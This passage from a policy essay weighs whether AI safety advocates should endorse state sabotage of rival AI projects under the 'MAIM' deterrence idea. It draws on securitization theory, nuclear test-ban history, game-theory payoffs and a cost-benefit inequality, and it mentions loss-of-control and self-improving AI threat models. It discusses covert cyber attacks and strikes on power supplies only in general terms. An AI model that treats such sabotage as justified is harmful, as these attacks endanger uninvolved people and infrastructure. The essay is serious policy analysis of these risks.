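Polls may show whether voters would accept sabotage, but officials would decide when to carry it out. Safety advocates could persuade a government that some foreign AI projects are dangerous enough to attack, but then have no say over which projects it attacked or why.

### How a danger becomes a security matter

Researchers in Copenhagen developed the theory of securitization around the end of the Cold War. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver compared calling something a "security" problem to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words performs an action. Officials who use the word claim a special right to do whatever is necessary to block the threat. Wæver warned that the state and its elites ultimately decide what this right covers and can easily use it to serve themselves.

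In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a book. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they distinguish a securitizing move, in which someone declares a threat to survival, from a successful securitization, in which a relevant audience, such as the public or other members of the elite, accepts the claim. Success brings "endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind", according to a passage from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*.

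Hendrycks and colleagues make a securitizing move when they tell governments that a rival's superintelligence could threaten their survival. If officials accept this, they become the ones who tell legislators and the public what the threat is and what it justifies. They may also change what the measures are meant to protect. MIRI speaks for humanity as a whole, but Wæver argued that security has no established tradition apart from state security. A defence ministry that adopts the extinction argument will probably ask first what it means for its own country.

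Environmentalists faced a similar choice when some of them began to call pollution and climate change security threats. The label seemed likely to bring urgent action and money. Wæver collected several warnings against it, two of which apply closely to AI. One is that security policy deals with contests between opposing wills, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional. The other is that the label encourages people to think of "us" and "them", which draws attention away from their own country's part in the problem.

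Security officials have far more practice countering adversaries than preventing accidents. They may therefore concentrate on the risk of a rival monopolizing superintelligence, even if an advocate came to warn them about an accidental loss of control over AI. They may also focus mainly on foreign laboratories, although American companies build many of the most advanced systems.

McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that securitization theory is too narrow, partly because it focuses on what powerful people say and on the moment when they intervene. That criticism is fair for AI, where much of the change has come gradually through export rules and military contracts. Critical Legal Thinking notes that some critics think climate change is dangerous enough to deserve securitization, and a safety advocate could say the same about superintelligence. The theory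 doesn't settle whether they are right, but it does explain why the power to define the threat tends to end up with the state.

### The decisions an endorser gives up

| Decision | What a safety advocate might want | What a government could choose |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Strong evidence of an uncontrolled superintelligence project | Signs that a rival is catching up |
| Who is the target | The project itself | The rival's wider AI industry or its power supply |
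| Whether the rule binds its own state | Yes | No |
| When it ends | When inspectors confirm that the project has stopped | When the rivalry ends |
| What the public learns | The evidence, and the result | Nothing |

Even an honest government would have trouble telling when the trigger for sabotage had been met. Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four phases, from both countries pursuing it to both having it. CNAS warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Officials would then have to act on indirect signs, such as the size of a data centre, though a large one can also serve ordinary customers.

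The list of targets can grow for practical reasons. In restating the MAIM argument, Delaney mentions strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier AI training needs. Homes and hospitals may use the same electricity, so a policy that an advocate endorsed with only chips in mind could also endanger people with no connection to AI.

An end date for sabotage is hard to set because an attack usually delays a project without destroying the knowledge behind it. If an attack delays a project by six months, a government that still fears the project will have to consider another attack six months later. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will give way to cooperation once tensions ease, but repeated attacks would make that less likely.

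Advocates can write better answers into their proposals, as MIRI did in its draft treaty, but a government doesn't have to accept the whole proposal. It could adopt the argument for force and leave out the inspections.

### From "nobody" to "not our rival"

Suppose an advocate proposes that nobody may build a superintelligence they can't control. Officials agree, but there is no accepted test for control, so they judge the developers instead. They can inspect companies at home but know little about those in the rival country. Soon they are asking the rival to prove that its project is safe, and no proof would satisfy them. If a domestic project is close to finishing, the policy then amounts to a rule that the rival may not build superintelligence first.

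Each of these steps sounds reasonable, but the final rule differs from the first. The table compares both rules with MAIM, assuming that every project is one state's bid for dominance.

| Project | Nobody may build uncontrolled superintelligence | The rival may not build it first | No state may seek dominance alone (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's, uncontrolled | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Rival's, controlled | Allow | Stop | Stop |
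| Own, uncontrolled | Stop | Allow | The rival stops it |
| Own, controlled | Allow | Allow | The rival stops it |

A safety advocate and a nationalist could campaign together for years if the only project anyone discussed was an uncontrolled foreign one. They would discover their disagreement when their own country came close to building something dangerous, and by then the nationalist might not need the advocate any more. (MIRI would stop all four projects.)

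American policy mixed safety with rivalry before MAIM. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of concern about AGI and partly because officials believed the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Schmidt, who later co-authored the MAIM proposal, had warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI.

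The belief that AI could give one country irreversible dominance can support either restraint or haste. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to explain why rivals would sabotage a bid for monopoly. In a RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, participants debated what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company did, and often proposed more investment and looser energy rules for American companies. The size of the advantage they expected from being first also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis less stable. Advocates who repeat the dominance argument to deter a race may therefore persuade some listeners to join it.

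Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee on competition with China that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with Beijing might be possible if both sides could verify it. He also wanted the American military to receive new AI within days, and American AI to spread abroad before allies had to choose China's. A committee could easily adopt his proposals for faster deployment without pursuing the deal.

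### Why one-sided sabotage loses the restraint

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, use a game to explain why its supporters think each country must race. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. The points only rank the outcomes by each country's preference. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

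MAIM is supposed to make racing alone less attractive. If sabotage reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so restraint depends on each side trusting the other to hold back.

Now suppose only the United States can carry out effective sabotage. China's payoff from racing alone falls to 1, but the American payoff from doing so is still 4. The United States therefore does better by racing, whatever China does. China expects this and races too, so under these assumptions one-sided sabotage doesn't stop either country from racing, and each ends up with 2.

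*Superpowers and AGI*, which angered Chinese commentators, is much closer to this one-sided case than MAIM is. Stokes expects rivalry and coordination to coexist, so he isn't proposing an unlimited race. But his scenario exercise is about stopping China, and he doesn't recommend one on when Americans should stop themselves.

His advice to prepare to steal Chinese AGI makes the difference in aims clearer. A stolen copy would restore the balance of power, but for someone worried about losing control of AGI, it would mean that a second country had a system it might not be able to control.

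### What secrecy hides from advocates

Advocates could object publicly if they learned that a government had misused their argument, but covert sabotage would make the misuse hard to discover. The best-known example of state sabotage by software is Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Private security researchers began to expose it in 2010, after it had spread beyond its target. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially accepted responsibility, so experts who wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had no official account of who approved the operation or under what conditions.

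A Chinese data centre might lose three months of work, and Beijing might blame the United States. A safety advocate who had supported sabotage only against uncontrolled superintelligence would not know whether the loss was an accident, whether the Americans had caused it, or whether the project met that condition. Condemning the United States could mean condemning an attack that followed the advocate's own rule, or one that never happened, but people in China could take silence for approval.

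An advocate who joined the government and received a security clearance would learn more but could tell fewer people, and officials could revoke the clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. His career as a government adviser ended in 1954 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

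Victims and security companies can publish evidence of sabotage, as they did with Stuxnet. Advocates might therefore eventually learn of misuse, but probably after other officials had treated the operation as a precedent.

### What the test-ban scientists had to accept

Scientists who opposed nuclear testing in the 1950s wanted to influence a security policy without adopting all its assumptions. In *Containing science*, the historian Paul Rubinson distinguishes several ways they tried to restrain the arms race. The chemist Linus Pauling used his fame to appeal to the public. Eugene Rabinowitch worked through informal diplomacy, while Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner advised the government from inside.

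The public campaign was strong. Rotblat calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity from its tests, and news coverage of his findings increased public anger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Within two weeks, 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's 1957 appeal for a complete test ban. The advisers had a different kind of leverage, because presidents needed them to judge whether instruments could detect secret Soviet tests.

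In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but President Kennedy promised the military that underground testing would continue in order to win support for it. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

Rubinson concludes that the scientists had to uphold the nuclear deterrent, rather than question it, to influence policy. He adds that their expertise became a weakness in the congressional debate because equally qualified scientists, such as the physicist Edward Teller, disputed the value of a ban. A reader of an article by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht quoted this conclusion in a comment and thought that AI safety experts could face the same problem.

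Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* that the government came to treat science as a purely technical activity serving national security, and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional". AI safety advocates who get officials' attention by discussing sabotage might find that those officials want their estimates of Chinese progress but not their reasons for stopping American projects.

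The comparison has limits. The test-ban scientists accepted an existing deterrent in exchange for a treaty that restricted it, while people who endorse sabotage would help justify a new threat and might get nothing in return. Scientists who refused to accept deterrence were not permanently sidelined either. The *Review of "Redefining Science"* (2017) notes that those who had lost favour with policymakers for their moral arguments found a new role by the 1980s, as grassroots opposition to nuclear weapons grew.

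### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

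In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for risks to national security, but the department also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In September the centre published an evaluation that found models from China's DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the result as proof that American AI dominates.

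In another comment, one of Leicht's readers explained that safety is about the harm "we" might do to others, while security is about the harm others might do to "us". The American centre's new duties fit the second description well. Its evaluation of DeepSeek may be technically sound and useful to DeepSeek's customers, but Lutnick used it to support a national rivalry.

The British case is more encouraging for people who want to work with security officials. The institute has kept studying whether developers could lose control of their models, and in 2025 it began a large international programme to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. It stopped studying some subjects that mattered to the AI ethics community but kept most of its technical work on catastrophic risk.

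Neither government changed the name because someone had endorsed sabotage. The American change followed an election that brought in an administration hostile to AI regulation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, so security language did not protect the institute from him. Leicht similarly argues that if advocates tell Congress they now work on security, members will ask how that differs from safety, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would be a poor answer.

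### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had more leverage over the American military than any campaigner, because the military was using the company's AI. Anthropic accepted work on intelligence analysis and cyber operations but did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

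On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, which could also stop defence contractors from using its models in their military work. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

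Anthropic's dispute was about uses of its product that it had explicitly excluded, and the company could withhold the product and go to court. An advocate can do neither if the government misuses their published argument, because anyone can quote a paper on deterrence without the advocate's permission.

A judge still accepted part of Anthropic's case, and the conflict made the limits on military AI a public issue. Anthropic could achieve this because both sides knew what the contract said. An advocate who endorsed a covert attack on a foreign data centre would have no contract to enforce.

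### The White House and calls to slow down

In July 2026 Trump said that the United States must become "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" and that whoever won the race would "win, period". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) contrasted these remarks with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and worried that such talk ignored the dangers.

Two months later, the leaders of the companies in the race asked for more caution. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its main point. Trump rejected slowing down. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside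 auditors.

So the administration accepted safety measures that did not require the United States to slow down, and it had also agreed to regular talks with China on AI. This evidence covers only a few weeks and one president, whose view could change. But Amodei and Altman have far better access to the White House than most safety advocates, and they could not persuade it to slow American companies. An administration with this view might welcome a safety argument for delaying China but reject the same argument at home.

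### Would governments do it anyway?

Defenders of MAIM can reply that none of these decisions depended on safety advocates endorsing sabotage. The chip controls and a congressional commission's proposal for an American project to build AGI both came earlier. If governments will treat AI as a security matter whatever advocates do, advocates who stay silent leave the subject to people who care only about winning, and give up whatever small control they might have had over the result.

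This is a strong reply. Unlike a general appeal for caution, MAIM also gives nationalists a selfish reason for restraint, because an American bid for monopoly would invite Chinese sabotage. Even an official who doesn't care about foreigners or distant risks can understand that. One of Leicht's readers went further and suggested that governments should count uncontrolled AI itself as a potential adversary. The United States and China would then share an enemy, which might bring them closer together.

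Experts have sometimes changed security policy. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent much of the 1960s arguing that biological weapons were a poor investment for the United States, because cheap weapons of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. He knew Henry Kissinger, who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and gave him papers on the subject. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Meselson had expertise and personal access, and it helped that many military officers saw little use for the weapons.

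Scientists had some influence on missile defence as well. Kraft (2018) describes how the Pugwash conferences became a place for second-track diplomacy, in which people without official authority explore ideas that governments may later negotiate. American scientists there tried to convince Soviet colleagues that defences against nuclear missiles would drive both sides to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. The scientists' influence came from contacts in both countries, and endorsing sabotage could put contacts like these at risk. The scientists could not decide how long the policy lasted, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

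Wæver gives a Cold War example of changing the threshold itself. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated many contacts with the West as security threats. Western politicians who favoured détente first reassured these governments that nobody would overthrow them, then negotiated over which contacts the governments would tolerate. This moved some subjects out of security policy and back into ordinary politics. Insiders in AI policy might similarly persuade both governments that ordinary commercial AI and joint safety research are not grounds for sabotage.

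These examples support the claim that insiders can shape a policy, but in each the experts wanted states to limit or give up something. Outsiders could often check whether a state had kept its word, since seismographs can detect underground explosions and satellites can photograph missile defences. Biological weapons were the exception, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty that banned them. Someone who persuaded a government to limit covert sabotage would have the same trouble checking whether it had complied.

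## Can the benefits outweigh the costs, and can the costs be reduced?

Someone could accept every cost described so far and still endorse sabotage if the threat of it made a catastrophe much less likely. The benefit of endorsing it depends on how well sabotage would work and how much one more endorsement would change what governments do.

### The case for organising the threats

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of MAIM by describing what they expect states to do anyway. If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use it peacefully. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. On this view, the race to superintelligence creates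 the danger of an attack based on poor intelligence, and would do so even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

The proposal adds order through escalation ladders, inspections and talks about what counts as a threat. Governments would also avoid fortifying their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They consider this the most plausible way for one state to become dominant, and a plausible way for everyone to lose control of AI.

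Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats can lead to cooperation, and they call deterrence an "organic pathway" to agreements that states could enforce. Wary governments won't agree to halt AI development unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they won't hurry to build an inspection system without a strong reason, such as the fear of sabotage.

Barnett and Scher, who reject a sabotage regime as too dangerous, partly support this argument. They write that the regime would be more stable if countries could see more of each other's projects and dismantled some of their AI infrastructure, so that nobody could build dangerous AI quickly in secret. With those changes, it would resemble the internationally agreed "off switch" they want. They mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty of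 1922, under which countries destroyed existing warships. These treaties show that states can accept such limits, but neither resulted from threats to sabotage the other side's forces.

### Why critics doubt it would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can usually tell where it came from and be almost certain of retaliating. AI progress comes in small steps, so a rival may never have a clear reason to act. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen American models.

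Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards. MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. A lead of a few months could also become very large once AI systems do the research. They add that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

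Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same fact against MAIM. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. If vague nuclear threats protect the American power grid, they may protect American data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja would need to explain why such threats deter attacks on the grid but not on data centres. They expect norms to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as a form of aggression, but that has not happened yet.

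Governments may also misjudge what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies would tend to count chips and data centres, although better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less hardware than comparable American ones. The essay also suggests that American officials could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is about to build superintelligence.

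Even if each of two governments has only a 2% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is about 33%. Not every mistake would lead to an attack, but each government would know that its rival might be about to make such a mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would reduce these errors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says this is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without inspections. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with vague limits and clarify them through talks and mild early interference. That could work if dangerous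 AI takes years to develop, but it would fail if the last steps took days. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put an intelligence recursion at months to years.

The two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. MIRI wants governments to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because rivals can see these more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier limits if waiting for a recursion proved too late. The drawback of MIRI's line is that it would delay some benefits of advanced AI as well as the dangers.

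The threat of sabotage may also give its target little reason to stop. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A government that thinks it has even a modest chance of finishing despite sabotage may therefore decide to try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a government would still have to spend heavily on protection and would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. Their reply shows that threats could make a race slower and perhaps safer, but not that they could prevent one.

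Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that the first state to build superintelligence could use it to block an attack meant to stop the project. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power or give its rival a good reason to attack. He repeats the RAND commentary's warning that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If he is right about the pace, the fear of a sudden monopoly is a poor justification for sabotage. The fear of losing control of an AI is harder to dismiss, since an accident could happen even if no country had a lasting lead.

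### How much time would an attack buy?

Even successful sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

In a published model of physical attacks on computing hardware, even extensive attacks delayed the target by only roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeded three years. The target can build new data centres, give its surviving chips to its leading project, and keep improving its algorithms so that it needs fewer chips. In some versions of the model, concentrating the chips this way left the leading project with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

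These figures depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress, and they assume the target government is determined to continue. A government that decided to negotiate after an attack might stop for much longer. The model also leaves out cyber attacks, which MAIM mainly relies on, so it is of little use in judging whether milder sabotage could work.

A delay of two or three years could be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence. But a government that had just been attacked would probably move its projects into protected military sites and put winning ahead of safety. So a year gained by sabotage is probably worth less than a year gained by agreement.

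### The value of sabotage and the value of endorsing it

These arguments are mostly about whether sabotage would be useful. Members of the AI safety movement deciding what to say in public also have to estimate what their statements would change. Endorsing sabotage could be a mistake even if sabotage is worthwhile, for instance if governments would do it without the endorsement.

This problem is worse if, as the defence of MAIM holds, states will prepare to sabotage one another whatever anyone writes. An endorsement can then be credited only with making the threats more orderly, not with the sabotage or any resulting delay. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the original paper similarly described its recommendation as preserving the mutual vulnerability of AI projects while the technology changes. The commenter conceded that the paper could have been clearer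 about whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation.

A person could also think any attack would be disastrous but support threatening one, hoping nobody would have to carry it out. Russell reasoned roughly this way. But a foreign government judges a threat mainly by the military forces and past conduct of the state that makes it. An essay by a safety researcher would add little to the threat's credibility, and foreign scientists might still remember who wrote it.

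The costs of an endorsement also come sooner than the benefits. Foreign scientists and other outsiders can lose trust as soon as they hear of it, whereas the benefits depend on a government changing its policy.

### A break-even rule

A simple inequality can compare the two sides. Endorse sabotage only if:

p × b > d × c

- p is the chance that the endorsement changes government policy.
- b is the resulting cut in the risk of catastrophe, after subtracting any added risk of war.
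- d is the fall in the chance of international cooperation that the endorsement causes.
- c is the cut in the risk of catastrophe if cooperation succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that an endorsement has a 2% chance of changing policy, and that the new policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points. Suppose the endorsement also lowers the chance of cooperation by 1 percentage point, and that successful cooperation would cut the risk by 20 points. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 points, twice the benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of changing policy would have to exceed 4% to justify the endorsement.

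Few researchers could claim a 4% chance of changing a great power's policy with one statement, though a former chief executive of Google might. But fame would probably also increase the damage, since people are more likely to treat a well-known speaker as representative of the movement. Fame strengthens the case for endorsement only if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises d.

The answer also depends on the length of the delay, which changes b. Suppose the new policy has a 50% chance of delaying dangerous AI, each year of delay lets safety research cut the risk by 4 points, and the policy adds 1 point of risk from war. If the delay would last three years, the policy cuts risk by a net 0.5 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 5 points, the figure used above.

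| Delay if sabotage works | Net cut in risk (b) | Chance of changing policy needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 point | 20% |
| 3 years | 5 points | 4% |
| 5 years | 9 points | About 2.2% |

So the length of the delay, which ranges from one to five years in the published model, can determine whether an influential person could justify an endorsement or almost nobody could. The risk of war matters just as much. If the policy added 6 points of risk from war instead of 1, a three-year delay would bring no net benefit, and no amount of influence would justify endorsing the policy.

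The result reverses if talk of sabotage makes cooperation more likely. If the endorsement raised the chance of cooperation by 1 point instead of lowering it, the 0.2-point cost would become a benefit, and the total gain would be 0.3 points. A supporter of MAIM would then have reason to speak even if they had little hope of changing policy.

However, in the pathway that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, rivals accept inspections because another state has threatened them, so an endorsement contributes only if it changes what that state does. Suppose the endorsement itself still lowers the chance of cooperation by 1 point, but a new policy, if it came about, would raise that chance by more. For the endorsement to break even, the policy would have to raise the chance of cooperation by more than 25 points if p is 2%, or by a little over 8 points if p is 3%. The effect of threats on cooperation can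 therefore justify an endorsement, but only if that effect is large or the speaker has unusual influence.

Supporters can also dispute d, the amount by which one more endorsement lowers the chance of cooperation. Contact between Chinese and Western scientists has not visibly declined since the best-known endorsements. If d were only 0.2 points, the expected cost would be 0.04 points, and a 2% chance of changing policy would be more than enough to outweigh it. Nobody has measured d, and the lack of visible damage is consistent with either value.

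The reactions of other audiences also affect the expected cost. For example, an endorsement might drive away domestic allies and lower the chance of a strong national safety law by half a percentage point. If such a law would cut the risk by 10 points, the expected cost would rise by 0.05 points and the required p from 4% to 5%. Other reactions could reduce the expected cost, because security officials and part of the American public might trust a movement more if it supported sabotage. The inequality also leaves out harms unrelated to catastrophe. A Chinese researcher who lost a job because of unfounded suspicion would be harmed even if the policy lowered the risk for everyone else.

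The rule has to count the costs to the whole movement, and individuals may not do that. A person who endorses sabotage may gain attention and access to officials, while colleagues who said nothing lose some of their foreign contacts. People may also overestimate the value of an endorsement. Suppose that endorsing sabotage would be a mistake, and that 20 prominent people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one of them endorses it is about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Anyone who concludes that an endorsement is worthwhile should therefore ask why others who have considered it disagree.

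### Ways to lower the cost

A safety group doesn't have to choose between endorsing sabotage and ignoring it.

| Public stance | How it lowers the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis without advocacy | Asks nobody to use force | Readers may report it as an endorsement |
| A rule that also binds one's own state | Makes a hidden national motive less likely | Rivals may not believe the promise |
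| Support only under a treaty | Gives the force a common legal basis | Countries outside the treaty have not agreed to it |
| Public dissent by other groups | Shows that endorsers don't speak for everyone | Dissent about effectiveness reassures few people |
| Silence | Gives critics nothing to quote | Outsiders may assume agreement, and private support may leak |

A group can analyze state sabotage without advocating it. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, say explicitly that they are examining only whether the world will work as MAIM predicts. A group can also, without taking a position on force, promote measures that Delaney's later review identifies as useful whether or not one wants a sabotage regime, such as research on how to verify an agreement, technical work on controlling AI, and closer government attention to domestic AI projects.

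Journalists may still ignore the distinction, as TechRadar did with Stokes's report. Analysts could reduce this risk by stating their own view early, in a sentence reporters could quote. They would also have to leave out details that might help someone plan an attack. Foreign readers may distrust even a careful study of attacks on their country. By taking this stance, supporters of sabotage who believe that threats could prevent extinction would also give up a chance to say so.

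**Rules that bind one's own state.** In the earlier Bayesian example, an endorsement that also covered the speaker's own country raised suspicion much less than one aimed only at rivals. An advocate can go further by asking their own country to give something up. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Guest (2026) suggests that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, which would give its rivals less reason for preventive action.

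Rivals might not believe such a promise, because a state that later became dominant could break it without being punished. Delaney considers building the promise into the AI, with developers instructing it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and other countries would need a way to check the instructions.

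RAND's alternatives to MAIM also include measures that rivals may find threatening. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike can't disable it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering military uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intentions if a rival fortified its projects and refused inspections. So even if a promise not to attack reassured China, the accompanying construction could worry it.

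These plans also do not address much of the safety movement's main concern. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not a way to restrict the pace of AI progress. Barnett and Scher warn that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to dominate each other, both might rush to build uncontrollable AI for economic reasons. A safety group that supported restraint between states would need a separate plan for limiting AI development.

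Yudkowsky and MIRI support sabotage only under a treaty, which has advantages over calling for one state to act alone. The target can know the rules in advance and avoid an attack by following them. Force also has to wait until several governments have accepted that superintelligence is dangerous, which makes it harder to accuse the attacker of acting only in its national interest.

The same condition makes the endorsement less useful for now, because a government can't act on the advice if no treaty exists, but critics can already quote it. An advocate could avoid much of the damage by first campaigning for inspections and limits on training, and leaving enforcement to the governments that negotiate the treaty. MIRI would object that governments need to know from the start how a treaty would stop a country that ignored it. Readers might also suspect that an advocate who avoided the question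 was hiding the answer.

**Public dissent by other groups.** People in and around the movement have openly criticised MAIM, including in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. The magazine published the essay on observation five weeks before his reply. This open criticism makes it hard to claim that the movement has one position on sabotage. Simpson and colleagues also expect moderates to benefit more from a radical flank when they openly distance themselves from it, as these critics have.

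But most of these critics ask whether sabotage would work. A Chinese scientist who read them would learn that attacks on Chinese data centres might fail or lead to war, but not that the critics oppose such attacks in principle. Some of the alternatives would also alarm that scientist. Wildeford and Delaney describe, without recommending it, a strategy in which the United States fortifies its projects, threatens massive retaliation and keeps open the possibility of a "decisive US victory".

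Dissent would reassure foreign scientists more if a group said that it would oppose unilateral sabotage even if the sabotage were likely to succeed, and just as firmly if the target were a rival of its own country. Several groups could say this together, so that outsiders would not have to guess how many agreed. They would draw more attention to the proposal they rejected and lose the support of members who think force might one day be necessary. They should make the statement only if they mean it.

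A group with no view on sabotage can reasonably say nothing, especially if few people associate it with the subject. Silence becomes more harmful when a well-known colleague endorses an attack, because outsiders who look for disagreement will find none. A short statement that the colleague speaks only for themselves would then have little downside.

Silence is much riskier for a group that supports sabotage in private, because private advice can become public, as Russell's letter to Marseille did after he had denied supporting preventive war. Confidential advice may still look attractive, since insiders can have more influence on policy than people who write essays, and foreign scientists won't hear of the advice unless it leaks.

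The expected harm from secret support depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose open support would lower the chance of cooperation by 1 percentage point, and secret support would lower it by 3 points if discovered, because people would also feel deceived. Secret support is then worse on average than open support if the chance of exposure is above one in three. Exposure could also hurt groups that had never supported sabotage, because their denials would become harder to believe.

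Keeping advice confidential is less dangerous than deceiving people about it. Officials often need private advice, and an adviser who declines to discuss it in public has not lied. Advisers create the greatest danger when they tell foreign colleagues that they oppose sabotage but recommend it to their own government. They can limit the harm from a leak by keeping their private advice consistent with their public statements, even if they must turn down some opportunities to influence policy.
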